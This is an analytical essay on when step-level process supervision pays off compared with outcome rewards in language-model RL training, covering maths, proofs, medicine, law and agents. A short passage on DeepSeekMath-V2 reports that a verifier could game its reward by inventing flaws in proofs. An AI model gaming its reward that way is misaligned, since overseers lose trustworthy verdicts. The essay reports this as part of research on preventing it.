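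The mathematics is also less secure than the agreement suggests. In the theorem as stated, for n steps and T examples, the error with step labels is at most proportional to n × ln(T/n)/T, and the error with outcome labels is at least proportional to n × ln(T)/T. The factor n cancels, so with 20 steps and a million examples these bounds differ by a factor of only about 1.3. Outcome labels could still need many more examples, but proving the n/ln n ratio would take a stronger lower bound. Guo also concedes that the absolute sample requirements are too loose to be informative for large models, and presents the ratio as the useful result.

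Guo counts labelled solutions rather than individual judgements. On MATH, step labelling needed 4.8 times fewer solutions than outcome labelling, but each solution required about 14 judgements, so step labelling took roughly three times as many judgements in total. If each judgement cost the same and rollouts were free, outcome labels would be cheaper even under the theory that favours step labels.

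### Putting prices on the bounds

None of these papers compares the full cost of the two methods, but we can compare them roughly by treating the extra factor of H as the actual difference. If process supervision needs N rollouts, outcome supervision then needs H × N. Both need H × N labels, because each step-labelled rollout has H labels and each outcome-labelled rollout has one. If a step label and an outcome label cost the same, total labelling costs are equal, and process supervision is cheaper because it uses fewer rollouts.

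More generally, process supervision is cheaper if a step label costs less than an outcome label plus slightly less than the cost of one rollout. The next table uses H = 10 and the earlier assumptions of half a cent per short maths rollout, including any automatic check, and $0.42 per human step label. Its other two assumptions are that judging a whole solution by hand costs as much as labelling its ten steps, and that an agent rollout costs $5, which is an invented figure. Each entry is the cost of either one step-labelled rollout or the ten outcome-labelled rollouts that would replace it.

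| Situation | Process supervision | Outcome supervision | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with an answer key, human step labels | $4.21 | $0.05 | Outcome, 84 times |
| Maths with an answer key, Monte Carlo step labels | $0.19 | $0.05 | Outcome, 4 times |
| Proofs that people have to judge | $4.21 | $42.05 | Process, 10 times |
| Agent rollouts at $5 each, automatic outcome check | $9.20 | $50.00 | Process, 5 times |

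Process supervision is more attractive when rollouts are expensive, and less so when answers can be checked for free. A learned PRM the size of the policy would look even better than the labels in the table, because it adds only about 20% to a rollout's compute. But the bounds assume true step rewards, not a PRM's estimates. Measured speed-ups have also been much smaller than tenfold, such as the 2.5-fold gain with PRIME.

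All these figures apply worst-case bounds to ordinary tasks and ignore constant factors, so the smaller advantages in the table could easily disappear. The first row is more robust, because human step labels would break even only if outcome supervision needed about 840 times as many rollouts. A longer horizon can quickly change that, as the lock example shows. Opening a ten-switch lock by random attempts takes 1,024 tries on average, or about $5 at half a cent each, while labelling one attempt costs $4.21. With 20 switches, random attempts would cost over $5,000 and the labels about $8.

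## In which data regimes does process supervision pay?

Step labels are worth collecting when they cost less than whatever they replace. There is usually little to save on maths problems with an answer key. There is more to save when no program can check the answer, when right answers often rest on bad reasoning, when the policy almost never succeeds, when each rollout is expensive, or when problems are scarce.

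### When no program can check the answer

Someone competent has to read a proof even to give it an outcome label, because it has no final answer to compare with a key. By the equal-cost argument, labeling each step as well should add almost nothing to the cost. Even so, two large proof projects paid experts for one verdict per proof.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and trained two models in three stages:

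1. Mathematicians gave each proof in a sample of model-written ones a single score: 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fatally flawed.
2. A verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and then predict the score. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the experts' score.
3. A policy learned to write proofs that the verifier scored highly, and to assess its own proofs accurately.

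One label per proof gives a verifier no feedback on its reasons. The reward in stage 2 depended only on the score, so a verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof 0 and inventing the flaw. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's written analyses, trained another model on those grades, and multiplied the reward by that model's grade. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The gain may be overstated, because the same grading model was used for both the reward and the measurement.

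Experts did less work as training went on. In the last two rounds, the verifier analysed each new proof several times, the grading model checked the faults the verifier reported, and no person labelled anything. The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. To do this, it used a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses per problem before the first revision. Shao and colleagues did not train a version on step labels, so their results don't show whether step labels would have worked better.

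The second project suggests that verdicts may be much cheaper than step labels. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 former olympiad contestants and finalists marked 5,062 model-written proofs correct or incorrect, each with a short justification, in four weeks. Even if all 13 worked 40 hours a week, they spent at most 25 minutes per proof, compared with two and a half hours per solution for the Hard2Verify step labels. Hard2Verify's three rounds of review explain part of the difference, but a sixfold gap makes equal cost unlikely.

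The verdicts were also enough to train a good judge. An 8-billion-parameter model judged 70.7% of test proofs correctly before training on the verdicts and 83.8% afterwards. With a vote over five attempts, it reached 88.1%, compared with 90.8% for GPT-5 and 90.4% agreement between two people. The test proofs came from the same collection as the training proofs. Training also improved the model's judgments of other proofs, but by less.

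GPT-5 judged the 292 test proofs for $118, or about 40 cents each. At $40 an hour, 25 minutes of a person's time costs about $17. Model judging is less useful to a developer whose policy is itself the strongest model, because most of the models judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with at least 84.8% of those by each other model.

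Another option is to have the policy write its proofs in a formal language such as Lean, which a program can check. In 2025, models were still much worse at this than at writing proofs in ordinary language. The best formal model in the comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues solved under 19% of a set of Putnam problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of a subset in ordinary language. A newer agentic system had already reached 50%. Formal tools can label steps as well as whole proofs, and Zheng and colleagues describe FOVER, which used them to train a PRM. Progress in formal proving would therefore make both kinds of label cheap.

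### Medicine and law

In medicine, even the answer key to a multiple-choice exam may be unreliable. For one part of FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues chose 319 exam questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong. Two clinicians answered each question and criticised the model's reasoning, each taking a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the key's answer, so the researchers marked them unreliable. If the median is close to the average, the work took about 83 minutes of clinicians' time per usable question.

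Step labels from experts are no more certain. In another part of FindTheFlaws, two doctors independently reviewed 2,383 sentences of model-written arguments about surgery. Both criticised 598 sentences and only one criticised another 479, so they disagreed about 44% of the sentences that either criticised. In law, three attorneys reviewed each of 522 sentences, and for 20% of them only one attorney objected. A developer could buy a third opinion on every disputed sentence, but at these rates a fifth of the dataset would need one.

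Physicists have similar trouble locating mistakes. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on which step contained the first error. Annotators can also miss a mistake entirely. Some of the solutions that *LSR-Ben* discarded had wrong answers even though the annotators had found nothing wrong with the reasoning.

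PRMs for these fields mostly avoid relying on experts. According to Zheng and colleagues, the medical system MedS³ starts from about 8,000 human-curated examples and expands them with tree search and rule-based checks, while VersaPRM covers several domains with machine labels and a small manual check. The rule-based checks need answers that a program can verify, so MedS³ doesn't show what happens when such answers are unavailable. Poor machine labels may explain why the earlier 14-subject comparison, which included health and law, didn't favour step labels, so it is still unclear whether they are worthwhile in medicine and law.

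### When right answers hide wrong reasoning

The more often a model reaches right answers through bad steps, the more a developer could gain from judging the steps. Published rates of this differ greatly because researchers count different things.

Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Of their 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those contained a false step. The argument for the answer depended on the false step in only two of the 24. In eight others, the false step was in a side exploration or the model repaired it. In seven it was in a supplementary claim, and in seven it was a slip in calculation or algebra that left the answer unchanged.

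In one of the two serious cases, the question was whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is placed on its bridge. The model's answer, "down", was correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency, but its reasoning relied on the fall in amplitude, which is the wrong quantity.

*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a far higher rate of unsound reasoning behind correct answers in olympiad-style maths. People checked 117 correct answers and found the reasoning unsound in about half. On one group of problems, the reasoning was unsound in all 13 correct answers.

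| Source | Right answers | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | 154 | A false step the argument relied on | 1.3% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 154 | Any false step | 15.6% |
| *Right Is Not Enough* | 117 | Unsound reasoning | 50.4% |

The model matters too. When Dekoninck and colleagues required a valid proof as well as a right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%, although their final-answer scores were similar.

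If a developer only wants right answers, the 1.3% is probably the relevant figure for recent models, and it leaves little for step labels to fix. The 15.6% matters when users will read the working. Both figures are imprecise, because the lead author had to settle the location of the error in 16 of the 24 cases, and the annotators knew the right answers, which may have made them more forgiving.

Answer checks also fail when the key is wrong or the checker rejects a correct answer, and step labels are an odd remedy for either problem. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and judged the reference answer wrong or unphysical in 16. *TinyV* (2025) used two language models to look for correct answers among maths solutions that a checking program had rejected. The rate of wrongful rejection varied by source and exceeded 50% for one, mostly because the answer or the key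 contained words as well as symbols. Correcting the key or the checker fixes these errors for every future rollout, which step labels can't do.

Rewarding sound reasoning can make a large difference where faulty reasoning is common. Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy twice on the same 9,000 maths problems, for 200 steps each time. One run rewarded right answers. In the other, a reward model of the same size scored each solution from 0 to 10 using a marking guide for that problem. According to a judge model, the policy trained on outcomes solved 26.7% of AIME 2024 problems with sound reasoning in at least one of 1,024 attempts, compared with 62.6% for the policy trained with marking guides.

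Some of the improvement may come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the guides and scored the reward model's training examples. It was also the judge, although a check against human verdicts found no bias towards either policy. The reward model had to write an analysis of every rollout, which adds about 40% to the FLOPs by the earlier rule of thumb, so the outcome run could have been longer with equal compute. Among the types of error, unexplained jumps to the right answer fell from 175 to 50, while errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions had become longer.

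This supports judging the reasoning, but not labelling each step. The reward was one number per solution, and the guide took one Gemini call per problem to prepare. Mang and colleagues estimate that scoring steps directly would have taken about 200 calls per problem. An existing 7-billion-parameter PRM was also much worse than their own model at detecting right answers with faulty reasoning (F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.69).

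### When the policy almost never succeeds

GRPO learns nothing from outcome rewards when every rollout in a group fails. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, all n rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 16, that is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%.

| Success rate | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% empty | 0.1% empty | Almost none |
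| 1% | 85% empty | 53% empty | 8% empty |
| 0.1% | 98% empty | 94% empty | 77% empty |

At a 1% success rate, the policy needs 100 rollouts on average for each success, so larger groups don't produce more successes for the same compute. They only make it more likely that a success has failures in its group to be compared with.

Less than 85% of the compute is wasted, because a developer can skip the policy update for empty groups, and the update takes most of the FLOPs. By the earlier rule of thumb, without a reference model, each useful group at a 1% success rate takes 2.4 times the compute it would take if no group were empty. It takes about 5 times as long, because generation is the slow part. At a 10% success rate, the extra compute is 6%.

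A PRM as large as the policy would add 25% to the compute for every group. If the policy learned as much from a failed group with PRM scores as it does from a mixed group with outcome rewards, the PRM would save compute whenever the success rate was below about 4%. That assumption is generous, because the PRM would have to distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones on the hardest problems, where PRMs are least accurate, with no successful rollout to correct its scores.

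Most cheap sources of step labels also fail when the policy rarely succeeds. At a 1% success rate, Monte Carlo labelling with eight continuations would reject a correct step about 92% of the time if the step didn't improve the policy's chances. An implicit PRM is also hard to train in this case, because it learns from correct solutions. The step labels would have to come from people or a stronger model.

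An alternative is to train on easier problems. Switching from problems with a 1% success rate to ones with a 10% rate removes nearly all the waste without any labels. PRIME, for example, dropped problems that were too hard for its policy. As the policy improves, some of the hard problems become usable. Training on easier problems works only if the developer has problems of intermediate difficulty that teach the skills the hard ones need.

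More rollouts can also find rare successes. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model made 4,096 attempts at each of 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 and reached the right answer at least once on 68. After ordinary GRPO training, it did so on 71. At half a cent per rollout, 4,096 attempts cost about $20 per problem, about as much as six human-labelled solutions at the earlier estimate of $3.33 each.

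But many of those rare successes may be lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 4,096 random guesses would include the right answer with a probability of 98%. If a policy actually solves a problem once in 1,000 rollouts and guesses the answer equally often, half of the rewarded rollouts are lucky guesses. Models also guess better than chance. When Mang and colleagues made their outcome-trained policy answer without writing out any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test.

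In their results on AIME 2024, the outcome-trained policy reached the right answer within 1,024 attempts on about 58% of problems, but fewer than half of those problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning. Extra rollouts are therefore a weaker substitute for judging the reasoning than the arithmetic of empty groups implies. Easier problems avoid this trouble because genuine solutions far outnumber lucky ones.

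### When each rollout is expensive

An agent may need many searches or tool calls to finish one attempt, so learning more from each attempt can be valuable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Process vs. Outcome Reward* with a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. At each turn it writes a query, extracts evidence or gives an answer.

To get step labels for their method, ReasonRAG, they had GPT-4o explore a tree of possible actions for each question. The value of a partial attempt is an average over k ways of finishing it:

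Q = (1/k) × Σ v × α^s

Here v is how well the final answer matches the reference, s is the number of steps, and α is a constant of at most 1 that penalises long attempts. With α = 0.9, a correct attempt scores 0.73 if it takes three steps and 0.59 if it takes five.

Finishing every attempt while building the tree would have been slow, so a language model graded unfinished attempts against the known answer. On a question about which of two films had the director who died later, an attempt that looked up the wrong directors scored 5, and one that found both dates of death scored 88.

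The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on the resulting 13,289 pairs of better and worse actions. They also trained the same model with outcome rewards, and measured how often each version's answer exactly matched the reference answer on five sets of questions.

| Training | Questions | Average exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.0% |
| Imitating the better actions | About 5,000 | 23.9% |
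| Outcome rewards | About 5,000 | 21.3% |
| Outcome rewards | About 10,000 | 32.0% |
| Step preferences (ReasonRAG) | About 5,000 | 34.5% |

With 5,000 questions each, training on step preferences scored 13 points higher than training on outcome rewards. However, the outcome-trained policy finished slightly below the untrained model, which suggests that its training had barely begun to work. Doubling its questions to 10,000 raised its score by almost 11 points. Search-R1, an existing outcome-trained model, used 90,000 questions and scored 32.8%, hardly more than the 10,000-question run. Much of the headline reduction from 90,000 questions to 5,000 therefore comes from comparing against a baseline that used far more questions than it needed.

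The count of 5,000 also leaves out discarded questions. The researchers started with 9,000 and kept the 4,603 that yielded usable pairs. Because GPT-4o had to work on all 9,000, the outcome run with 10,000 questions is a fairer comparison, and the lead over that run is only 2.5 points.

ReasonRAG's policy also learned from the actions of a stronger model, GPT-4o, while the outcome-reward runs did not, which complicates the comparison. Imitating GPT-4o's better actions gave only 23.9%, so copying alone doesn't explain the result, but learning from the contrast between its good and bad actions may have transferred much of its skill. The two methods also used different training algorithms. ReasonRAG needed fewer hours on the team's own GPUs, but those hours can't include GPT-4o's work.

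Even so, the pattern is consistent with step rewards helping more on longer tasks. The two methods improved about equally fast on questions that need a single fact, but ReasonRAG did better on questions that need several. The worst-case bounds on horizon also support this. DARS had more mixed results, but its annotation cost less than a fifth of a cent per attempt, which would be negligible if each attempt cost dollars.

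### When there are few problems

More rollouts on the same problems eventually repeat what the policy has already learned, but step labels can teach it more from the same set. Good problems can be scarce at the highest difficulty. Yeadon and colleagues began with 228 physics questions. Only 144 were text-only with an exact answer, 99 of those needed several steps of physical reasoning, and a pilot and further exclusions left 79.

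Step labels can be cheaper when new problems need new reference answers. At the earlier price of $40 an hour, a reference answer that takes ten minutes costs $6.67, not counting the cost of writing the problem. The same money buys human step labels for two solutions, or Monte Carlo labels for about 37.

ReasonRAG offers some indirect evidence that process supervision helps when problems are scarce, since training on step preferences from about 5,000 questions improved the policy more than outcome training on another 5,000 did. The discarded questions and GPT-4o's help weaken that evidence. A cleaner test would vary the number of problems and keep the source of the labels fixed. Step scores and answer checks tied on PURE's 8,000 problems, so a small problem set doesn't guarantee an advantage.

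Developers can also generate more problems and label the solutions with a verifier they already have, as *AutoPSV* did. This could work for proofs too, because a verifier like the one in *DeepSeekMath-V2* can score a new proof from the problem statement alone. Scarcity is more serious where each problem depends on something a model can't invent, such as a patient's record or a court's decision.

### The regimes side by side

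| Regime | Dearest resource | Favoured method | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers, plenty of problems, regular success | Compute for rollouts | Outcome rewards | Fairly strong for accuracy, though some small policies gain from added step scores |
| Proofs that no program can check | Expert hours | Whole-proof scores and a verifier that explains its verdict | Moderate: strong results, but no direct comparison with step labels |
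| Medicine and law | Expert hours | Undecided | Weak: experts often disagree, and machine labels are noisy |
| Right answers with faulty reasoning, where the reasoning matters | Reliable judgement of reasoning | A reward for the whole argument, not only the answer | Moderate: one controlled comparison, with help from a stronger model |
| Success rate of about 1% or less | Genuine successes | Easier problems first, then step labels from people or a stronger model | Weak: mainly arithmetic |
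| Long, expensive agent rollouts | Rollouts and tool calls | Step rewards | Moderate: several gains, but few fully matched budgets |
| Few distinct problems | New problems with answers | Step labels, if new problems cost more | Weak: indirect |
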